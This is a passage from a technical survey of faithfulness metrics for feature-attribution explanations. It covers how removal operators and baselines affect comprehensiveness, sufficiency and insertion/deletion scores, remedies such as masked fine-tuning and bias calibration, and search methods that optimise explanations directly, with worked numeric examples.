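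The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT and 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, it led by up to 2.42 points for BERT and 4.72 for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Deletion, which DeYoung and colleagues used when they introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency, was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2.

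Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator, which is surprising because it is the only method designed to produce realistic text. Accuracy may be a poor test of realism for this method. If the evaluator removes most of a positive review and a language model fills the gaps, the result may be an ordinary negative review. The classifier would then fail to predict the original label even though the input was not strange. Accuracy is a more convincing measure of strangeness for the other operators, which add no new words.

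### Training the model on reduced inputs

Choosing a good operator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hase and colleagues propose making reduced inputs familiar by including them in the training data. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They choose the tokens at random because running an explainer on every example during training would take too long.

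The dictionary example shows why this should help. If 60% of the words in the dictionary are positive and the training data include blanked-out entries with their original labels, the best output for a lone mask token is about 0.60. Both models would learn this whatever their seeds, so "great" would have a comprehensiveness of about 0.35 in each.

Hase and colleagues tested the procedure with BERT on SNLI, using every operator except marginalising, which was too slow. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between operators almost disappeared, though the attention mask was still 2.23 points ahead of zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed. On ordinary inputs, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were often much worse on models trained this way, even for explanations found by search.

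The training copies don't exactly match the inputs used in the metrics. They keep at most half of the tokens, while Hase and colleagues' comprehensiveness uses texts that keep at least half. The tokens removed from the copies are also chosen at random, while an explainer removes particular words and a search removes whichever words give the best score. A model trained on random gaps can still behave oddly on a text with only its adjectives removed.

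Madsen and colleagues deal with both points. Their procedure, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch intact and masks each text in the other half at its own rate, drawn at random from 0% to 100%, so the model trains on every degree of masking. They then test whether texts masked in the order given by an explainer are still in-distribution for the model, by comparing its internal activations on those texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts.

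Madsen and colleagues applied masked fine-tuning to RoBERTa on 16 datasets with five seeds each. Accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic datasets. With every word masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning met this standard, but normally fine-tuned models did not. The explainers' masked texts consistently passed the familiarity test only when the model had masked fine-tuning. Passing means only that the test found no significant difference, which is weaker than proof. The test also flagged some fully masked texts on which the model's accuracy was fine, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of such texts in the validation data.

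Occlusion was consistently more faithful than gradient-based explainers on these models, as measured by masking words in order of importance and comparing the loss of accuracy with that from random masking. On SST-2, occlusion scored 51.6, against 31.8 for integrated gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. Madsen and colleagues argue that occlusion benefits because masking no longer produces strange inputs. They could not check this by measuring occlusion on normally fine-tuned models, because they consider the metric invalid for those models. Occlusion also has the advantage of using the same mask token as the metric.

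Both procedures require developers to train the model differently. If a hospital already uses a classifier, an explanation of a retrained version may not apply to decisions the original has made. Hooker and colleagues' test always has this problem because it trains new models only for evaluation. The methods of Hase and colleagues and of Madsen and colleagues avoid it only if the developer deploys the model trained on reduced inputs. Madsen and colleagues' method is also designed for models with a mask token. Most current chatbots predict text from left to right and have no such token, and Madsen and colleagues leave extending the method to these models for future work.

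### For images, the baseline can decide which explainer wins

Evaluators of image explanations almost always replace pixels instead of deleting them, and the replacement is called the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, sort the options into four groups:

- a single value, such as zero (black), the mean or the median;
- Gaussian or uniform noise;
- values from nearby pixels, either averaged, which blurs the region, or shuffled;
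- images that keep part of the original's frequency content, such as the positions of its edges but not their strength.

Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with realistic content.

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 images. When they repeated the deletion test with different baselines, the ranking of the methods changed considerably. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing the baseline that suits it.

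The same thing can happen with two features and a linear model, where out-of-distribution inputs are not a problem. Let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $x = (1, 3)$, so the output is 5. The gradient explainer scores the features by their weights, 2 and 1, and ranks $x_1$ first. Integrated gradients and occlusion, with a baseline of zero, score them by weight times value, 2 and 3, and rank $x_2$ first. The table gives the comprehensiveness of both rankings, averaged over removing zero, one and two features.

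| How the evaluator removes a feature | $x_1$ first (gradient) | $x_2$ first (integrated gradients, occlusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | (0 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 2.33 | (0 + 3 + 5) / 3 = **2.67** |
| Add noise that averages −½ | (0 + 1 + 1.5) / 3 = **0.83** | (0 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.67 |

Each explainer scores best under one of the baselines. Setting $x_2$ to zero removes its whole contribution of 3. Adding noise changes both features by the same amount on average, so only the weights matter.

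Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models with any number of features, and for insertion as well as deletion. With a zero baseline, the best ranking orders the features by weight times value, so integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal. With added noise, they conclude that plain gradients are optimal, but this proof contains a slip. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, which raises the output when the weights are positive, so the best ranking would start with the smallest weight. Their conclusion is correct for noise with a negative average, as in the table. Whether the noise average is positive or negative, the best ranking depends only on the weights, so it still differs from the best ranking under a zero baseline. If the noise averages zero, the expected output never changes and all rankings tie.

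Two constant baselines can also produce different rankings. Replacing feature $i$ with a value $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. If the average values of the two features are 0 and 2.5, replacing them with their averages lowers the output by 2 for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should now come first. A large $x_2$ contributes a lot compared with zero but little compared with a typical input. Both comparisons are accurate, and the choice of baseline determines which ranking scores better.

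### Why a stable ranking may not be reliable

In Picard and colleagues' experiments, which covered 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, insertion ranked the explainers much more consistently than deletion. They argue that this consistency is misleading. They measure how unfamiliar an image is by comparing the model's internal representation of it with the nearest one from the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of the baseline, so it favours explainers that get the model back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, whichever baseline the evaluator uses.

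The concern about insertion also applies to sufficiency, which is similar, but the reassuring finding about deletion does not extend to comprehensiveness. The deletion score is the area under the confidence curve, and most of that area comes from the first steps, when confidence is still high and the image is nearly complete. Comprehensiveness instead adds up how far confidence has fallen at each step. Suppose confidence stays at 0.9 until 20% of the image has been removed, then drops to 0.1. The first fifth of the steps accounts for 69% of the area under the curve, but all of the comprehensiveness comes from the remaining steps, when the image is less complete. The two scores rank explainers identically, since one is a constant minus the other, so the share of a score that comes from strange images depends partly on which of the two formulas the evaluator uses.

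Combining the two tests does not solve the problem either. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which is the image version of the comp-suff difference. They found that this combined score ranked explainers consistently. When Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, the ranking still depended on the baseline. Picard and colleagues suspect that the earlier study included too few baselines that remove information thoroughly.

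A good baseline should remove the information in a region without making the image unfamiliar to the model. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both well, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. The model usually predicted some class confidently even when the image contained only the baseline, so a region that looks empty, such as a grey square, may still count as evidence for a class.

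Inpainting produces realistic images but has the same weakness as marginalising over words. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, which distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If an attribution correctly highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generative model fills the gaps around the dog with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

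Picard and colleagues instead generate a baseline for each model. They search for an image that makes all the activations in the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no signal. This baseline offered a better compromise than the others. However, it looks very different from model to model, and the search may not find the best possible image.

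### Removing part of each word

An evaluator can also avoid removing words completely by using the "soft" versions of the two metrics. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, the word's attribution score is the probability of setting each number to zero. If the embedding has 768 numbers and "innovative" scores 0.51, about 392 of them are set to zero. For sufficiency, the score is the probability of keeping each number. Because the scores are used as probabilities, they have to lie between 0 and 1.

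Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary metrics by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric gives an explainer's attribution a better score than a random one. Over five explainers and four datasets, diagnosticity was 52.9% for soft comprehensiveness, against 39.4% for the ordinary version, and 46.2% for soft sufficiency, against 34.9%. On news articles, however, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version (29.4% against 38.5%). These figures are all well below the roughly 75% that Chan and colleagues found for the ordinary metrics, but Zhao and Aletras tested different explainers, which did not include LIME or occlusion.

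The choice of removal method also affects which explainer looks best. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, had the second-lowest diagnosticity of the five explainers under ordinary comprehensiveness and the highest under the soft version.

Soft removal may not solve the out-of-distribution problem. A half-erased embedding doesn't correspond to any word, and higher diagnosticity doesn't show that such inputs resemble the model's training data. Soft removal also brings back a problem that the ordinary metrics avoid by fixing how many words to remove. If an attribution gives every word a score of 1, soft comprehensiveness erases the whole text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it, so both scores are perfect. Anyone who optimises for the soft metrics would have to limit the total attribution score.

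One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may illustrate this. Integrated gradients gave similar attribution scores to all the words in a news article about the American softball team. With sufficiency converted so that lower is better, the ordinary metrics gave this explanation a poor 0.186 for comprehensiveness and 0.984 for sufficiency, while the soft metrics gave it a nearly perfect 0.997 and 0.038. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the model may have relied on all the words equally, in which case the ordinary metrics were unfair. But uniformly high attribution scores would produce nearly perfect results on the soft metrics whatever the model relied on.

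Researchers have nevertheless adopted the soft metrics. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two scores together to compare explainers on large language models. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports them alongside the ordinary versions because removing features completely might produce out-of-distribution inputs.

### Correcting skewed predictions

Removing features can also push a model's predictions in a particular direction, an effect known as missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An explainer or metric that relies on such predictions would treat the irrelevant parts as important.

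The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class on reduced inputs, $x'$, and on full ones, $x$:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies on } x' \;\big\|\; \text{class frequencies on } x\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the full scans but for only a fifth of the reduced ones, the bias is about 0.19. Errors can cancel out, so the bias is also zero if equal numbers of scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour".

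Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the bias without retraining the model. It replaces the model's logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that predictions on reduced inputs match the model's original predictions on the full ones as closely as possible. For a classifier with four classes, this means fitting 20 numbers, which takes seconds. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimisation methods can find the best $W$ and $b$. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion removed.

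They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the three image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Using the average colour as the baseline reduced it only to 0.097, and changing the network so that it could ignore missing patches reduced it to 0.150. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while the model's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213. Retraining on reduced inputs left a bias of only 0.0007 on brain scans, but 0.170 on a set of medical exam questions. MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all proportions.

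Sridhar and colleagues also found that LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency on corrected models, which they take as evidence of better explanations. This evidence is weak because the correction pushes predictions on reduced inputs towards the original class. Confidence in that class tends to be higher whichever features remain, so sufficiency can improve even if the explainer ranks the features no better. Comprehensiveness tends to fall for the same reason. A lower score is normally considered worse, but Sridhar and colleagues, who call it "sensitivity", count the fall as an improvement because it means the model is more robust.

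Such a correction may not change which explanation is best. In a model with two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the correction multiplies that gap by a positive number and adds a constant, the confidences change but their order stays the same. So the five-word set that preserves the most confidence before the correction also preserves the most afterwards.

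## How a search finds the best-scoring explanation

A search needs an exact definition of the explanation it is looking for. Zhou and Shah define it for any metric $m$ on which higher is better, which means reversing the sign of sufficiency. For an input $x$ with $L$ features, an explanation $e^*$ solves the metric if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathbb{R}^L$$

The explanation $e^*$ is a list of $L$ attribution scores that no other list beats on that input. An explainer can search for this list if it can compute the score, as it can for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It can't do this for some other tests. For example, researchers sometimes alter a dataset so that a model has to rely on certain words, then check whether attributions pick out those words. The explainer isn't given those words, so it can't compute the score it would need to search.

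For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a best explanation always exists because an input has a finite number of possible feature rankings. But finding it may take too long.

### Two metrics that occlusion solves

Zhou and Shah state a theorem that occlusion, which scores each word by how much confidence falls when only that word is removed, already achieves the best possible score on two simpler metrics. One is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the effects of removing each word separately. Occlusion's scores are those effects, so the correlation is 1. The other is the decision-flip metric, which equals 1 if removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label and 0 if it doesn't.

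For decision flips, the theorem holds when there are two classes. The label then changes when confidence in the predicted class falls below 0.5. Occlusion ranks words by how much removing each one lowers that confidence, so if removing a single word can change the label, removing the top-ranked word will.

With three classes the theorem can fail, as a made-up example shows:

| Text | Class A | Class B | Class C | Fall in A | Predicted label |
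|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | A |
| Without word u | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| Without word v | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 | B |

Occlusion ranks u above v because removing u causes the larger fall. But removing v changes the label and removing u doesn't, so occlusion scores 0 where an explanation that ranked v first would score 1. The theorem must therefore be restricted to two classes, a condition that Zhou and Shah's experiments meet. With more classes, an explainer could rank words by how much removing them reduces the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival. That lead is 0.20 for the full text, 0.10 without u and −0.02 without v, so v would come first.

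The theorem doesn't extend to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These metrics remove words in groups, so occlusion no longer guarantees the best score.

### Beam search step by step

Zhou and Shah search for the ranking with the highest comp-suff difference, $\Delta$. This score depends only on the order of the features, so the search can ignore the sizes of the attribution scores. The score is also an average with one term for each set of top features (the top one, the top two, and so on), a property they call additivity. The term for a set $S$ is $h(S)$, the model's confidence with only the features in $S$ minus its confidence with only the others. Once the search has chosen the top three features, it can compute the first three terms without knowing the order of the rest. It can therefore compare unfinished rankings of the same length.

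The beam search works like this, with $B$ as the number of partial rankings it keeps:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every partial ranking with each word that it doesn't yet contain.
3. For each extension, run the model on the chosen words alone and on the text without them, and add the difference to that ranking's running total.
4. Keep the $B$ extensions with the highest totals, and go back to step 2 until every word has a place.
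5. Take the complete ranking with the highest total. Give its top word a score of $L$, the next word $L-1$, and so on down to 1.

These scores would make every word look like evidence for the prediction, so the algorithm finishes by subtracting the same number from all of them. It chooses the number that gives as many words as possible the same sign as they have under occlusion. Zhou and Shah's demonstration uses the text "A triumph , relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness .", which has eleven words, counting punctuation marks. "Beautiful" gets the highest final score, 9.5, while "triumph" gets 8.5 and "its" gets 7.5. Only "darkness" gets a negative score, −0.5.

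This shift can't change the order of the words, so it doesn't affect comprehensiveness or sufficiency. It also can't always make the signs match those from occlusion. If the search ranks a word with a negative occlusion score, which is evidence against the prediction, above a word with a positive one, no single shift can give both words the right sign. The gaps between scores are also meaningless. "Beautiful" scores exactly 1 more than "triumph" because neighbouring ranks always differ by 1.

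The same algorithm works on anything the evaluator can remove. Zhou and Shah's software, solvex, can rank the sentences of a review, the columns of a table or the regions of an image. In one demonstration, it divides a photograph of a dog and a cat into a grid of 25 cells and ranks the cells separately for each animal.

### What the search costs

A sentence of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's experiments, has about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible orders, far too many to try. A search with one beam tests 19 candidates for first place, 18 for second place and so on, or 190 in total. Each candidate requires two runs of the model, which makes 380 runs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) counts runs the same way for image regions. By default, its own search scores only the regions it keeps, which takes one run per candidate instead of two.

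With 100 beams, the search tests up to 15,661 extensions in 31,322 runs, or fewer if the software stores results for word sets it has already tested. On one graphics card, Zhou and Shah's search took 0.38 seconds with one beam and 4.37 seconds with 100, while LIME took 4.75 seconds. They argue that a few seconds rarely matter, because people mostly use explanations to debug and audit models rather than to make decisions in real time.

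Long texts need much more computation, because one beam takes $L(L+1)$ runs, or 250,500 for a text of 500 words. Ranking sentences instead of words greatly reduces this number. For a seven-sentence review, one of Zhou and Shah's examples, one beam needs only 56 runs. But ranking sentences gives a coarser explanation, which can't distinguish the words within a sentence.

### Where greedy search fails

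With a single beam, the algorithm is a greedy search, which always takes the best next feature and never reconsiders. It can miss features that matter only in combination. In a hypothetical example with four features, $h$ has these values:

| Set of top features | a | b | c | d | a, b | a, c | b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Swapping the kept and removed features reverses the sign of $h$, so the values for the other sets follow from these. For instance, $h$ is −0.8 for {a, d} and 0 for {a, b, c}. The terms for no features and for all features cancel, so a ranking's score is the sum of its other three terms divided by 5.

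Greedy search ranks feature a first because a has the highest value for a single feature, 0.2. It then picks b or c, which adds another 0.2 to the total. The best third feature adds nothing, and the final score is 0.4/5 = 0.08.

A search with two beams also keeps the ranking that starts with b. Extending it with c brings the total to 0.9, well above the 0.4 for a and b. Adding a in third place leaves the total unchanged, so the score is 0.9/5 = 0.18, the highest possible. Greedy search gets less than half of that because it starts with a, which scores slightly higher than b at first.

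Any fixed number of beams can fail in the same way if enough other features look slightly better than the ones that work together. For a 19-word sentence, 100 beams can keep all 19 starting words, but the next step produces 342 ordered pairs, and the search has to discard 242 of them. Such losses seem to have been small in Zhou and Shah's experiments, where going from one beam to 100 raised the average difference from 0.697 to 0.720, with little improvement after ten beams.

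### An exact solution for short texts

Beam search isn't the only option for a sentence of this length. Each term of $\Delta$ depends only on which features are at the top and not on their order among themselves. Of all the ways to order the same top features, a search therefore needs to remember only the one with the highest total. Write $\text{best}(S)$ for that total. Then

$$\text{best}(S) = h(S) + \max_{i \in S}\, \text{best}(S \setminus \{i\})$$

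Here $i$ is the feature that comes last within $S$. The calculation starts from $\text{best}(\emptyset) = 0$ and works up to sets of $L-1$ features, since the end terms cancel. This is dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones.

In the four-feature example, the best totals for the pairs ab, ac and bc are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The best total for abc is therefore $0 + 0.9$, with a ranked third. No other set of three has a higher total, so this is the best ranking, and the calculation is certain to find it.

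Nineteen words have $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ subsets, and the model needs to run only once on each. Each run gives the model's confidence both for keeping the words in that subset and for removing all the others. The rest of the search is about five million simple comparisons. At the speed of Zhou and Shah's search with 100 beams, the runs would take about a minute.

Zhou and Shah call exhaustive search impossible at this length, but that applies only to trying every order separately. Searching over subsets of words could find the exact optimum for sentences like theirs, which would show how much the beam search misses. This soon becomes infeasible for longer texts, because each extra word doubles the number of subsets, and a 30-word sentence already has more than a billion.

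### Searching for sets instead of rankings

Hase and colleagues look for a separate set of words at each size, so their searches never have to build on an earlier choice. Their best method is parallel local search. To optimise sufficiency with $k$ words, it takes these steps:

1. Choose $k$ words at random and measure the model's confidence when it receives only those.
2. Swap a random chosen word for a random unchosen one. If the search has already tested the resulting set, keep swapping until a new one turns up.
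3. Measure the new set. Move to it if it scores better, and otherwise stay with the old one.
4. Repeat until the search has used 100 model runs.

Ten such searches run in parallel and share a record of the sets they have tested, so the procedure takes 1,000 runs for each set size. For comprehensiveness, the search looks for the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most.

Swapping lets the search undo a bad choice. In the four-feature example, swapping a for c turns the pair a and b into b and c, the pair that greedy search missed. A local search can still get stuck at a set that scores better than all its neighbours, but using ten random starting points makes this less likely. Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set early on to avoid getting stuck, but they preferred the simpler rule.

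They compared parallel local search with several other ways of choosing which sets to test, including the four in this table:

| Search | How it chooses sets |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws sets of the right size at random and keeps the best |
| Gradient | Gives each word an adjustable probability of being kept, samples sets from these probabilities and improves them by gradient descent |
| Taylor | Uses the gradient to predict which swap will help most, then makes that swap |
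| Ordered | Spends 250 runs on LIME, then tests sets in order of their total LIME score |

Gradient and Taylor search need access to the model's internals, while random, ordered and parallel local search need only its outputs. To keep the comparison fair, Hase and colleagues allowed each method a total of about 1,000 forward and backward passes through the network. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search.

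Random search is more competitive than it sounds when texts are short. Texts in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, average about 24 words. There are only 276 ways to choose two of 24 words, so 1,000 runs are enough to test every pair. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages of about 120 words, there are roughly $10^{16}$ ways to choose 12 words, so good guesses about where to look become valuable.

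The guesses can also be wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but removing a word is a large change, so Taylor search may predict the wrong swap. Ordered search adds up LIME's scores for individual words, so it will be slow to reach a pair such as "not" and "bad" if each word scores low by itself, even if together they strongly support the prediction.

### Optimising a mask

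Researchers were searching for image explanations before Hase and colleagues or Zhou and Shah. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi used gradient descent to find a mask, which specifies how much of each part of an image to keep. In the same year Dabkowski and Gal proposed explaining a prediction by the smallest region that is sufficient for it and the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Their approach fixes the effect and looks for the smallest region, whereas the usual approach fixes the size of the region and looks for the largest effect. Zhou and Shah call the proposal a notable exception, since these ideas are generally used to evaluate explanations, not to define them.

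Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly, and removal metrics don't provide one. Suppose an evaluator keeps every pixel with an attribution above 0.40. Raising a pixel's attribution from 0.30 to 0.39 has no effect on the score, but raising it to 0.41 restores the pixel. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the search can't use it to decide how to change the attributions. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* solves this with soft masks, which replace the yes-or-no decision with a number that rises gradually around the cut-off. A pixel just below the cut-off might be 45% present and one just above it 55%. The paper uses these masks to train the classifier, not to search for an explanation.

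A soft mask can score well by partly removing features, but the ordinary metrics remove them completely. Hase and colleagues' gradient search avoids this mismatch by using its probabilities to sample which words to keep, then running the model with every other word fully removed. It also checks the actual metric every 20 updates and returns the best state it has found.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a smooth version of insertion and deletion to train a separate attribution model for an image classifier. Once trained, such a model produces explanations directly, without a new search for each image. However, one model has to learn what makes a good explanation for every possible input. Hase and colleagues tried training a model to pick words in early experiments, but dropped the idea because it did far worse than other explainers.

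### Ranking the regions of an image

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, search directly for attributions that score well on insertion and deletion. They present their method as the first to optimise the metrics used to judge it, although Hase and colleagues and Zhou and Shah had already published searches of this kind. The method explains vision transformers, which are image classifiers that divide a picture into a grid of patches, commonly 14 by 14, or 196 in all.

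The method builds the ranking from both ends. It starts with a blurred image and repeatedly restores the patch that raises the model's confidence most, until confidence reaches 90% of its value on the full image. These patches rank highest. To order the remaining patches, it starts again from a black image and repeatedly adds the one that leaves confidence lowest. The patches it adds earliest rank lowest.

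Walker and colleagues avoid removing patches from the full image because removing one part of an object may have little effect while other parts remain visible. The same problem arises in the text with the words "great", "superb" and "plot". Removing "great" from the full text lowers confidence by only 0.05, but adding it to an empty text raises confidence by 0.40. Starting from an empty input makes the contribution of redundant features easier to detect. However, the top of the ranking depends on blurring and the rest on blacking out, and the choice of removal operator can change which features look important.

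Unlike the beam search, this method also makes the sizes of the attribution scores meaningful. It aims to give each patch a score equal to the change in the model's response when that patch is added. Using these changes directly might upset the ranking. In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, the response rises from 0 to 3 with the first patch, stays at 3 with the second and rises to 4 with the third. The patches would then score 3, 0 and 1, putting the third above the second. The method therefore uses the closest curve whose steps never get larger. With the total scaled to 1, this curve rises to 0.70, 0.85 and 1, which gives scores of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. A final correction breaks the tie in favour of the second patch.

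The best-scoring explanations tend to highlight very little. In a photograph of an elephant, the method highlights only the tusks, because they are enough for the model to classify the image. Walker and colleagues let users spread the attribution scores over more of the animal, but say this lowers the metric scores.

Their search is greedy at both ends, so it can miss combinations of patches. Other researchers have defended greedy search with a mathematical guarantee. *Less is More* (2024) divides an image into regions and treats the choice among them as maximising a submodular function. Such a function has diminishing returns, so a region never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. If the function also starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible value for any set of the same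 size. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that, because regions interact, real networks may not satisfy these conditions exactly, but maintains that greedy search still works well.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to the score that several of these methods maximise, which combines the effects of keeping and removing a set of regions. This score can be submodular only if each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are present. The score equals $h(S)$ plus a constant, so the same result applies to the terms that Zhou and Shah's beam search adds up.

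The symmetry of $h$ explains why. A feature raises $h$ by the same amount whether it joins an empty set or joins all the other features at the very end:

$$h(\{i\}) - h(\emptyset) = h(x) - h(x \setminus \{i\})$$

If each feature's contribution can only shrink as the set grows, but must be the same at the end as at the start, it can't change at all. In the text with "great", "superb" and "plot", each adjective raises $h$ by 0.45 whenever it is added and "plot" never changes it, so greedy search finds the best ranking. In the four-feature example, c adds 0.7 after b but nothing after a, and greedy search fails.

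Gu and colleagues also reduce the number of model runs, using an algorithm called PhaseWin. Ordinary greedy search tests every remaining region again at each step. PhaseWin tests them all once, accepts the best one, and sorts the others by how close their scores are to the best. It examines the strong candidates further in small groups, postpones the middling ones and discards the very weak. When the candidates' contributions have dropped far enough, it tests all the remaining regions again and starts a new phase. On one image classifier, with 50 regions per image, this cut the average number of runs from 1,736 to 872 but slightly lowered the insertion score. PhaseWin also ranks image regions for captions written by Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, by tracking the probability of selected words in the caption.

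To prove that PhaseWin's computation grows only in proportion to the number of regions, Gu and colleagues assume that regions fall into groups, where the first region from a group adds a lot to the score and later ones add little. Because $h$ is symmetric, a region adds the same amount whether it comes first or last in the whole ranking. A region that shares its group with others would have to add a lot if it came first and little if it came last, so the assumption can hold only if every group contains a single region. There are then as many groups as regions, and the proven limit on computation grows with the square of the number of regions, as it does for greedy search. Only the experiments therefore support the claim that PhaseWin is faster.

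*Less is More* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as the 2024 one, saves time in a different way. Its greedy search for the best region to add at the top of the ranking also identifies the candidates with the lowest values, which fill the ranking from the bottom.

### Searching over explainers and their settings

A search can also choose among existing explainers instead of building a ranking for each input. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that match social media posts with previously fact-checked claims. It searches over 11 explainers, including LIME, occlusion and several gradient methods, and over their settings, such as how many altered copies of the text LIME uses.

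Trying every combination would take too long when there are many settings, so the tool uses Optuna, a software library that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to test next. In one comparison, Optuna picked the same explainer as a test of every combination, with 14 trials instead of 35.

Kriš and colleagues score each candidate on faithfulness, which combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and on plausibility. To measure plausibility, they compare the attributions with explanations that people wrote for 512 pairs of posts and claims. An ordinary explainer doesn't have these human-written explanations. The search has much less freedom than a beam search, because every ranking it considers comes from one of the 11 explainers. It can't assemble an unusual ranking for one particular text, but it also can't score better than the best explainer on its list.

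With equal weights for faithfulness and plausibility, the tool recommended occlusion. Gradient SHAP was slightly more faithful (0.967 against 0.963), but occlusion agreed better with the human explanations (0.675 against 0.627). Most of the explainers scored above 0.94 on faithfulness, while plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68, so plausibility largely decided the result. Users can change the weights, but with no weight on plausibility, very small differences in faithfulness would decide among most of the explainers.

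## How well search-based explanations score

Zhou and Shah tested their beam search, with 100 beams, on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier using sentences from film reviews. They removed words by deleting them. The table gives average scores on the test set.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
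| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Beam search scored best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On the difference between the two, it beat LIME by 0.071, the same margin by which LIME beat SHAP. With a single beam, the search was more than ten times faster than LIME and still scored better.

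This result is unsurprising, because the search computed the score while choosing its ranking and the other explainers did not. It shows that rankings can score better than LIME's on these metrics, but not whether the higher-scoring rankings are more faithful.

### Can one ranking be best on both metrics?

Zhou and Shah think that first place on both metrics suggests an explanation could be optimally comprehensive and optimally sufficient at once. But a ranking can beat five explainers on both metrics and still fall short of the best possible score on either. In a made-up example, a classifier reads the text "fine, not bad" and gives these probabilities of a positive review:

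| Words kept | all | none | fine | not | bad | fine, not | fine, bad | not, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The best single word to keep is "fine". The best single word to remove is "not", because that leaves the mixed verdict "fine, bad". The two metrics therefore favour different rankings:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
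|---|---|---|---|
| fine, not, bad | 0.3375 | **0.1625** | **0.175** |
| not, fine, bad | **0.4125** | 0.2875 | 0.125 |

The bold scores are the best among the six rankings. Searching for the highest difference yields the ranking that starts with "fine", whose comprehensiveness is 0.075 below the best. Searching separately for each metric would show how often this trade-off occurs in real reviews, but Zhou and Shah searched only for the highest difference.

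### Metrics that the search did not optimise

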